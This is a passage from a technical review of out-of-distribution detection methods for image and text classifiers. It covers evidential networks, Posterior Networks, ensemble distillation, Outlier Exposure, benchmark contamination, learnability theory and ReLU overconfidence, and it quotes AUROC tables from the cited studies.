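Two of their experiments support this reading. First, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four OOD datasets. Smaller values consistently gave better detection, so the networks worked best with a very large target precision, up to about 10,000. Second, they replaced the reverse KL loss with a plain squared-error objective that pushed the networks towards the same behaviour. Detection was about as good, which suggests that the Dirichlet derivation contributes little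 to performance.

### Counting the examples nearby

For the coin, the missing ingredient was the number of tosses. The corresponding number for an image would be how many training examples resemble it. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann built this idea into Posterior Networks in 2020. The network maps an image to a short feature vector $z$, and a normalizing flow, a neural network that can compute exact densities, estimates how common such features are within each class. Shen and colleagues write the concentrations as

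$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + N\,\hat p(c)\,p(z|c),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\hat p(c)$ is the share that belong to class $c$. Where the density is close to zero, the output returns to the flat Dirichlet by construction. This answers the complaint that an ordinary evidential network can output anything far from its data.

The formula gives a count only if the density is multiplied by a volume. Here that volume is one unit of feature space, and the network determines the scale of that space. If it stretches a two-dimensional feature space by a factor of ten in each direction, every density falls by a factor of 100, and so does the evidence. Posterior Networks use the same penalised log loss, with its fixed target of $K + 1/\lambda$. A network can meet that target by stretching or shrinking its features, which makes the $N$ in the formula meaningless.

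Detection also fails if the network gives OOD images features similar to those of training images. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two-dimensional features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions of the plane, as intended, but the OOD images landed in the same regions as the training images. This is called feature collapse, and it can happen because the network only needs features that separate its known classes. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts* (2026) also ties the precision to an estimated density, so it could fail in the same way.

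### Distilling an ensemble

Bengs and colleagues noted that learning a distribution over class probabilities would require samples of class probabilities. An ensemble can supply them. In ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales introduced in 2020, several ordinary networks are first trained from different random starting points. Each of the $M$ networks gives a vector of class probabilities $\pi_j(x)$ for every training image, and a single new network learns to output the Dirichlet that makes those vectors most likely:

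$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi_j(x_i)\,|\,\alpha(x_i)\big).$$

The Dirichlet's spread now has a training target, which is the disagreement among the networks. Suppose three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance is about Dir(1.6,1.6). If they give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, it is about Dir(75,75). Only the new network runs at test time, so detection takes no more computation than with an ordinary classifier.

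Shen and colleagues propose a version based on the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. They train each network on a different random subset of the training set, which approximates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues. The resulting uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew, unlike that of the other methods they tested.

The next table gives their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with mutual information as the score. Belief Matching is an evidential method that uses the penalised log loss. The last column uses corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which are an example of covariate shift.

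| Method | SVHN | Clothing images | TinyImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning (squared error) | 96.2% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 98.7% |
| Belief Matching | 97.5% | 93.6% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| Posterior Network | 94.4% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 72.6% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8% | 92.7% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2% | 94.4% | 89.6% | 98.2% |

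On CIFAR-10, training the Dirichlet's spread toward a proper target improves detection very little. Bootstrap distillation beats Belief Matching by about 2 points on TinyImageNet and by less than a point on clothing images, but is slightly worse on the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues found a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. The density model in the Posterior Network brought no benefit. A later version, the Natural Posterior Network, had an AUROC on SVHN of only 17.8% when scored by mutual information and 67.0% when scored by differential entropy.

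The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum probability or entropy. Such classifiers had AUROCs of about 89% on TinyImageNet in the experiments of Malinin and Gales and of Nandy and colleagues. The networks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think the evidential methods beat this simplest baseline on TinyImageNet.

The prior network scored poorly even though Malinin and Gales reported 95.7% on TinyImageNet with the same loss. Shen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. Removing it improved the prior network's detection. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether outliers help in general, though it shows that training with them can be fragile.

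The distillation loss covers only training images, so the new network learns how much the ensemble disagrees about familiar inputs. The ensemble may disagree far more about an unfamiliar image, but the new network isn't trained on that disagreement and has to extrapolate. Shen and colleagues also assume that the networks in an ensemble will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others, but networks with the same architecture and similar data can make the same confident mistake. Distillation also loses part of the original appeal of a single network because it requires training an ensemble first, and bootstrap distillation kept improving as the number of networks rose from 5 to 100, especially on the harder tasks with CIFAR-100.

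### A Bayesian reading of the same loss

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach by deriving it from a generalised form of Bayesian inference, in which each label adds a chosen number $\tau$, instead of the usual 1, to the concentration of its class. After a label of class $y$, the updated belief is a Dirichlet with concentration $1 + \tau$ for that class and 1 for the others.

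The network receives only the image, so it has to approximate this updated belief without the label. Minimising the KL divergence between its output and the updated belief gives the penalised log loss, with $\lambda = 1/\tau$. A penalty weight of 0.01 therefore amounts to treating each label as 100 observations. Replacing the log loss with squared error gives a loss like that of Sensoy and colleagues.

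This is the same mathematics that Shen and colleagues used for their critique, with $\tau$ in the role of the target concentration. Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. They argue that vacuity was never a measure of uncertainty about the network's weights, which a single network cannot represent, and that it measures distributional uncertainty instead. In support, they show that for large precision the mutual information is approximately

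$$I \approx \frac{K-1}{2\alpha_0},$$

which is proportional to vacuity when the number of classes is fixed. For Dir(34,34,34), the formula gives 0.0098, and the exact value is 0.0097. It is less accurate for the flat Dirichlet that an unfamiliar input should get, at 0.33 compared with 0.265.

In the Bayesian reading, the +1 added to each class's evidence is a prior with a total strength of $K$. Several recent variants replace this total with a free setting $W$, so the vacuity becomes $W/\alpha_0$. If $W$ is 2 for every task, equal amounts of evidence give equal vacuity regardless of the number of classes, which would remove the mechanical inflation described earlier. However, an input with no evidence no longer gets a flat Dirichlet. With ten classes, it gets concentrations of 0.2, and the density gathers near the corners and edges of the simplex.

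Liu and colleagues combine such options in one framework and say its results on classification and OOD detection are comparable to or better than those of existing variants. The derivation justifies the form of the loss on labelled images, where each label updates a prior. An unfamiliar image has no label, so the derivation does not explain why the network should assign it little evidence.

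## How results depend on the choice of outlier data

Training on outliers can make a detector worse than one trained without them. Malinin and Gales trained prior networks on CIFAR-100 with the reverse KL loss, using TinyImageNet images as outliers and mutual information as the score. The AUROC was 100.0% on LSUN but only 57.8% on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing. An ensemble of five plain networks, trained without outliers, reached 85.6% on LSUN and 76.5% on CIFAR-10.

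Malinin and Gales blame the classifier and the outliers rather than the loss. They expect that a more accurate classifier and outliers that contrast better with the labelled data would help. Classifier accuracy is a weak explanation, because their prior networks were already more accurate than the single plain networks and their error was only slightly above the ensemble's (28.1% compared with 26.9%).

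The choice of outliers is a more likely cause. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*), so their images differ mainly in the objects they show. TinyImageNet images are shrunken photographs from another collection. A network can separate CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet by the general look of the images, and it will then mistake CIFAR-10 images for in-distribution ones. LSUN images, which are also shrunken photographs, look more like the outliers. Traces of resizing may even explain the perfect score on LSUN, although Malinin and Gales do not report how they resized the images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, had an AUROC of only 95.7% on LSUN.

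TinyImageNet also shares some classes with CIFAR-100, so the loss trained the network to output a flat Dirichlet for some of the same kinds of objects it was trained to classify. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the labelled images, and each TinyImageNet class makes up 0.5% of the outliers. If a shared class looked the same in both sets, $r(x)$ would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or 0.67, at $\gamma = 1$. With $\beta = 100$, the target precision for that class would fall from 200 to 167, compared with 100 for an outlier.

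Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on the confidence loss with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The outlier training raised its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution from 75.4% to 75.7%. This larger and more varied set of outliers did not harm detection, but it brought almost no benefit.

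Zhang and colleagues also used the confidence loss, with ImageNet photographs as outliers. Their CIFAR-100 classifier had an average AUROC of 88.3% over CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 76.6%, even if it detected TinyImageNet perfectly. Training with ImageNet outliers therefore doesn't necessarily ruin detection of CIFAR-10. However, Zhang and colleagues had removed the classes related to CIFAR from their outliers, and their loss has no target concentration that could be set too low, as a $\beta$ of 100 is for 100 classes. Poor detection of CIFAR-10 is therefore probably due to both the loss and the outliers.

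### Outlier Exposure

In Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune a trained classifier on the confidence loss, usually for ten passes through the labelled data with images and two with text. The outlier weight $\gamma$ is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They tuned their settings on noise and distorted in-distribution images, such as images with 16 patches shuffled, whereas Lee and colleagues had used images from each OOD test set.

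The outliers for SVHN and CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images also in CIFAR. The outliers for TinyImageNet and Places365 (images of 365 kinds of scene) came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding images in the standard 1,000-class version. For the text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia articles. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight to ten OOD test sets per classifier, with the maximum probability as the score.

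| Labelled data | Before fine-tuning | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions, by type | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers lowered the error to 4.26%. At a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the plain network wrongly flagged 34.9% of CIFAR-10 test images. Fine-tuning reduced this to 9.5%, and training from scratch reduced it to 6.2%.

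With many classes, a score other than the maximum probability works better for these networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which training minimises on outliers. For the TinyImageNet classifier, using this score instead raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Real outliers also did better than generated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' GAN code with its default settings on CIFAR-10 and got an average AUROC of 89.6%, compared with 88.1% for a plain network. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real outlier images raised the average to 97.2%.

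The main image collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer officially available. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) describes how Abeba Birhane, a doctoral researcher at the Irish software research centre Lero, found racist and misogynistic labels in academic image datasets. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images then withdrew it. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they explain that they collected the images automatically, using nouns from the lexical database WordNet, and that the images are too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive one.

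Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in their *outlier exposure* code repository. They removed images with divisive metadata and images of CIFAR classes or of the scene classes in Places and LSUN. The subset is a stricter choice than the original collection because LSUN and Places are common test sets.

### Variety, closeness and known classes

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from only some of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured the average AUPR, with OOD inputs as the positive class. The AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added little. It was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images. Using only 50,000 images from that collection made almost no difference.

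They also report that CIFAR-10 images were nearly useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Nandy and colleagues used the same pair of datasets and the same kind of loss, yet their AUROC on TinyImageNet rose by about 20 points. Different test sets probably don't explain the whole disagreement, since both papers tested on LSUN and textures. The training procedure may matter as well as the outliers.

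Outliers do not have to resemble the inputs that the detector will receive. Training with natural photographs as outliers improved the SVHN classifier's detection of icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. This fits Lee and colleagues' results with house numbers. For other classifiers, results depended much more on the content of the test images, as these AUROCs from Hendrycks and colleagues show.

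| Labelled data | OOD test set | Before fine-tuning | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 70.7% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |

For Places365, the outliers were mostly photographs of objects. The network learned from them to distinguish scenes from objects, but not known scenes from unknown ones. Outliers closer to the labelled data may help. With text, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after processing the outliers to look more like the labelled data, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also supports using close outliers. It compares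 house numbers, CIFAR-10 and generated images close to CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and recommends the generated ones.

Outliers closer to the training data do not always improve detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images failed to produce useful close outliers, because the network learned to recognise the noise and nothing more general.

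In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a network missed some OOD inputs when its training outliers covered only part of the region around the in-distribution data. They trained the network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra OOD class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines than to cups.

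Close outliers are also more likely to show known classes. This does more harm when each class makes up a smaller share of the labelled data. Suppose that 1% of the outliers show cats and look just like the labelled cats. With $\gamma = 1$, $r(x)$ for cats is 0.91 if there are ten equally common known classes, but 0.5 if there are 100. Such overlap is common in large collections. To build an outlier set for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and discarded 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. They call the remaining set TIN-597.

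### When outliers and test inputs share a source

Testing a detector on OOD inputs from the same source as its training outliers overstates how well it will work on users' inputs from other sources. In the first version of OpenOOD, a benchmark that tests many methods under the same conditions, some training outlier classes were also test classes. Zhang and colleagues, who removed the overlap in version 1.5, write that it had turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

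*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) still trains on outliers from a dataset that it also uses for testing. It trains a small network to combine several uncertainty scores, using 5,000 SVHN test images as OOD examples. The other 21,032 SVHN test images form one of its three OOD test sets. The two parts share no images, but the network has already been trained on house numbers like those in the test set. Ray reports an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 88.3% for an ensemble that was not trained on SVHN images.

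Even after shared classes are removed, the outliers and test images can come from the same source. The TinyImageNet classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues had an AUROC of 97.9% on unseen ImageNet classes, but its outliers were other ImageNet photographs. Some of its success may come from recognising the collection or how its images were cropped. But a shared source doesn't always help. CIFAR-10 and the outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier both came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and detection didn't improve.

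Resizing can create a similar shortcut. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes tests of CIFAR classifiers on LSUN photographs shrunk by different methods. The crudest method, which keeps the nearest pixel and discards the rest, leaves the most artefacts, and existing detectors have unusually low error rates on the resulting images. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes the standard shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets for this reason. Resized LSUN is still used, for example in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), although a careful resizing method would avoid the problem.

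### Known classes in the test set

An OOD test set that contains known classes rewards the wrong behaviour. Imagine a detector that accepts every known object and rejects every unknown one. If a share $c$ of the "OOD" images show known objects, the detector cannot distinguish those images from in-distribution ones, so it ranks them correctly only half the time. Its AUROC is then

$$(1-c) \cdot 1 + c \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

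STL-10 is an extreme case for CIFAR-10 classifiers because nine of the ten classes in each dataset match. The exception is that STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. The ideal detector would therefore score 55%, far below the 85% and 94% that Nandy and colleagues measured. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detection methods across datasets, also includes STL-10 among its OOD test sets.

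Smaller overlaps also matter when detectors' scores differ by fractions of a point. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, about 12% of the 10,000 test images. If all the removed images showed classes that the classifier knew, an ideal detector would score at most 94% on the full test set. Several published scores on TinyImageNet are higher than that.

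ImageNet has so many classes that it is hard to find OOD test sets free of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein reported in 2023 that more than half of the images in some of these test sets contained known classes. If half of the images do, even an ideal detector would score 75%. They built a replacement called NINCO by checking each image by hand, and OpenOOD now includes its 5,879 images.

The same problem can arise with text, even when the datasets share no examples. Hendrycks and colleagues treated IMDB film reviews as OOD for their classifier of film-review sentiment. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on these reviews from 54.3% to 85.9%. But the reviews express the same two sentiments the classifier was built to recognise, so a user would probably want them classified rather than rejected.

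### Near and far tests in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues divide OOD test sets into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the near sets are just those that are harder to detect, including NINCO.

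The table gives their average AUROCs for 18-layer networks over three training runs. Outlier Exposure used TIN-597 as outliers for the CIFAR classifiers and the other 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200. VOS generates its own outliers in feature space. ViM combines a trained network's features with its logits and uses no outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
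|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Outlier Exposure has clearly the best near scores in the table on both CIFAR datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the resemblance between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. On far inputs, methods that use no outliers can do better. LogitNorm, which keeps the size of the logits fixed during training, reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10. ASH, which removes part of a trained network's features at test time, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200, where Outlier Exposure did slightly worse than the plain maximum probability.

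In these experiments, the outliers helped more with difficult inputs, which are close to the labelled data, than with easy ones, because the outliers were also close to the labelled data. They included no digits and few plain textures, so the loss set no target for such images.

Accuracy fell by less than 0.6 points on all three datasets, and by 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe a significant fall in accuracy with the same outliers, labelled data and network size, so the size of the drop appears to depend on details of the training. Neither result is strong evidence about larger problems. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that the inventors of Outlier Exposure could not get it to work on full-size images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues left outlier-trained methods out of their tests on that dataset, partly because they had difficulty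 finding outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

Pre-training on a large image collection may be a more practical source of variety. Zhang and colleagues took DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and fitted only a final linear layer to ImageNet. The resulting classifier beat an ordinary classifier of the same architecture in accuracy and on every OOD test. DINOv2 had learned its features from diverse images that nobody had to label as outliers.

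### What labelled data cannot determine

Labelled data contain no information about which OOD inputs will arrive, a more basic problem that better benchmarks can't remove. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem using statistical learning theory in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled data and no OOD data during training, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk for every OOD source under consideration.

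They proved that this is impossible for any useful set of detectors if the OOD source can be anything. It is also impossible under fairly mild conditions when familiar and OOD inputs overlap. As a simplified example, suppose that a quarter of familiar inputs and all OOD inputs fall in one region, where nothing distinguishes them. The detector must either accept or reject the whole region, and its risk is the share of all inputs it handles wrongly.

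| Share of OOD inputs at test time | Risk if it accepts the region | Risk if it rejects the region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Accepting is better in the first case and rejecting in the second, but the labelled data are identical in both. If the detector rejects at random with probability $q$, its risk exceeds the optimum by $0.125q$ in the first case and $0.375(1-q)$ in the second. The larger of these two excesses is smallest at $q = 0.75$, where both are 0.094, and no amount of labelled data can reduce it further.

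AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so this example concerns the threshold, not the ranking. But the ranking can also fail when the OOD source is unknown. If the OOD inputs fell exactly where the detector's scores are highest, its AUROC would be close to zero.

Fang and colleagues also found cases in which detection is learnable. If only finitely many in-distribution sources are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each labelled data source, a single available detector comes close to the lowest possible error on familiar inputs and on unfamiliar ones, whichever of the allowed OOD sources occurs. They also show that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is flexible enough.

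The requirement of no overlap is less restrictive than it sounds, because the formal definition of OOD data proposed by Zhang and colleagues already requires OOD inputs to fall where familiar ones practically never occur. The number of possible digital images is also finite. But there are about $10^{7398}$ different colour images of 32×32 pixels, so a guarantee that needs enough data to cover them has little practical value.

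Training on outliers goes beyond this setting because the network sees data from one OOD source. The impossibility argument still applies to any two test sources that the outliers do not distinguish. A theorem about every allowed source also does not establish how well a detector will do on a typical one, where the regularities of real photographs may help.

### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

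Li and colleagues argue more directly that a classifier trained on known classes can measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, and that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%.

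To estimate how much of the error no detector could avoid, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of one OOD set. This "oracle" has an unfair advantage because it learns from labelled OOD examples, but it still made mistakes on difficult test sets. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. The features that best identified one OOD set were poor at identifying others.

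They argue that Outlier Exposure does not solve the problem, because the network can still output only the known classes. They add that features learned from one set of outliers often fail on another. For example, training with TIN-597 as outliers did not improve their CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of handwritten digits.

The best reply is that a network trained on outliers learns to estimate $r(x)$, either directly or mixed with uncertainty about the class, as Bitterwolf and colleagues showed by deriving the optimum. Li and colleagues call for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and $r(x)$ is such a probability for the chosen outliers. The list of possible classes is therefore no obstacle in principle.

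The oracle experiment is also inconclusive, because it measures what a linear classifier can extract from features that a network learned without outliers. If the outliers in the first demonstration had included dogs, the loss would have rewarded the network for learning how dogs differ from cats.

Li and colleagues accept that an extra class is the most natural remedy, but only if its examples represent the inputs the classifier will receive. They consider this unrealistic in areas such as autonomous driving, where each unexpected input is different. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can collect suitable outliers. The evidence on this favours Li and colleagues, because even very large collections brought almost no improvement on CIFAR-10 images or unfamiliar scenes.

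### Outliers from deployment

One way to get representative outliers is to collect the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives. Most of these will be familiar, which seems to make them unsuitable as outliers. In theory, though, the familiar ones do no harm to the ranking. If a share $\pi$ of the deployment inputs are OOD, the collected data have density $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. Using them as outliers gives

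$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma(1-\pi) + \gamma\pi\, p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

Only the ratio of the two densities varies between inputs, so $r(x)$ ranks them exactly as it would with pure OOD data, but the differences are smaller. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\pi = 0.1$, $r(x)$ is 0.53 for an input that never occurs among OOD data and 0.50 for one that is equally common in both sources. A network trained on limited data could easily fail to learn such a small difference. The confidence loss would also pull predictions on familiar inputs towards uniform.

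*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) avoids giving every deployment input the same target. Its method, WOODS, trains a detector to accept as few deployment inputs as possible while still accepting a fixed share of the labelled data, such as 95%, and keeping the classification loss below a set limit. If 10% of deployment inputs are OOD and perfectly separable from the familiar ones, the lowest possible acceptance rate is 85.5%, which consists of 95% of the familiar inputs and no OOD inputs. The detector can reach this rate without labels showing which deployment inputs are OOD.

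Here the outliers and test inputs can legitimately come from the same source, because the user has such data. The approach still depends on future unfamiliar inputs resembling past ones, and it cannot protect the classifier before the first data arrive. It also assumes that familiar inputs look the same in deployment as in the labelled data. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, every new image will differ from the labelled ones, and the training will reward the detector for rejecting images of healthy and diseased patients alike.

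## Inputs far from the data and adversarial inputs

The confidence loss does not constrain a network's output in regions with neither labelled data nor outliers, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network almost always gives one class a probability arbitrarily close to 1 when its input is multiplied by a large enough number.

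### Why confidence grows with distance

A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. A network has finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and some of them extend to infinity.

As a factor $t$ grows, the points $tx$ move along a ray from the origin through the input $x$. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$ for some fixed vector $v_k$ and constant $a_k$. The lead of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ over every other class therefore grows linearly with $t$, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

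A network with one input number, two classes and three ReLU units shows what this means for training on outliers. Let the first logit minus the second be

$$d(x) = 4 - 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, x-4) - 0.95\max(0, x-8).$$

Suppose that class one has its examples near $x = 0$ and class two near $x = 4$, and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 98% in both places. The training outliers lie between 8 and 10, where the predicted probability of class one stays between 50% and 52.5%. The divergence from uniform there never exceeds 0.0013, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But beyond 8 the difference between the two logits grows by 0.05 per unit in favor of class one. At $x = 100$ the network is therefore 99% confident in class one, even though class two's examples are closer. Adding outliers at 100 would fix the prediction there but leave the same problem further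 out, because a finite set of outliers covers only a bounded region.

To the left of zero, all three units are off and the confidence stays at 98%. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. They also point out that temperature scaling can't help, because it only slows the growth of the logits.

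Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues tested how much the theorem matters for images. They scaled up random noise images until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. They compared plain networks with networks trained by their own method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), which uses noise images as outliers and penalises the most confident prediction it can find within a fixed distance of each one.

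| Result | Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed | Plain | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor needed | ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images above 95% confidence | Plain | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clipped images above 95% confidence | ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

A large enough factor always existed, even after training meant to prevent this. Clipping pixels to the valid range hardly helped plain networks, so the problem also affects valid images, though unusual ones with many saturated pixels. ACET mostly removed the problem within the valid range, except on SVHN.

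Searching around each noise image was essential for detecting altered noise. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise images but without this search, its AUROC was 100% on new noise but 3.2% on noise that they had altered to raise the classifier's confidence. ACET, which includes the search, reached 99.9% on the altered noise with no loss of accuracy. Neither method improved detection of CIFAR-100 photographs, where all the AUROCs were between 85% and 86%.

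### A density model that forces confidence down

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could prevent overconfidence far away. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, by Meinke and Hein, supplies one, called CCU (certified certain uncertainty). CCU takes the formula for the optimal output under the confidence loss and builds it into the model, with estimates of the densities of the labelled data and the outliers:

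$$p(y|x) = \frac{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x)\, q(y|x) + \gamma\, \hat p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, \hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $q(y|x)$ is the softmax output of an ordinary ReLU network, and the two densities are explicit mixtures of 100 Gaussians each, trained together with the network. However confident $q$ becomes, no class can get more than

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K\xi}{1 + \xi}, \qquad \xi = \frac{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\gamma\, \hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

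Meinke and Hein require every outlier Gaussian to be at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one. The in-distribution density therefore falls faster with distance than the outlier density, and $\xi$ goes to zero. For example, suppose there are ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, and two Gaussians centred at zero, an in-distribution one with standard deviation 1 and an outlier one with standard deviation 2. The highest possible confidence is then 70% at the centre, 16% at a distance of 3 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

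This gives two guarantees. First, for any $\epsilon > 0$, one can calculate a distance from the training data beyond which every class probability is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$. Second, one can bound the confidence at every point in a ball around any chosen input by putting an upper bound on $\xi$ over that ball into the formula above. Distance here means pixel distance adjusted to how the training images vary.

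Meinke and Hein used the second guarantee to test other detectors. Around each of 200 noise images, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction, then searched it for images on which other networks are highly confident. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, every search found noise that received higher confidence than a typical CIFAR-10 image. The classifier's AUROC was 0.0% on these images, compared with 98.8% on ordinary noise. Evidential deep learning also scored 0.0%, while ACET scored 99.9%. CCU scored 100% because they chose balls in which its confidence is provably low.

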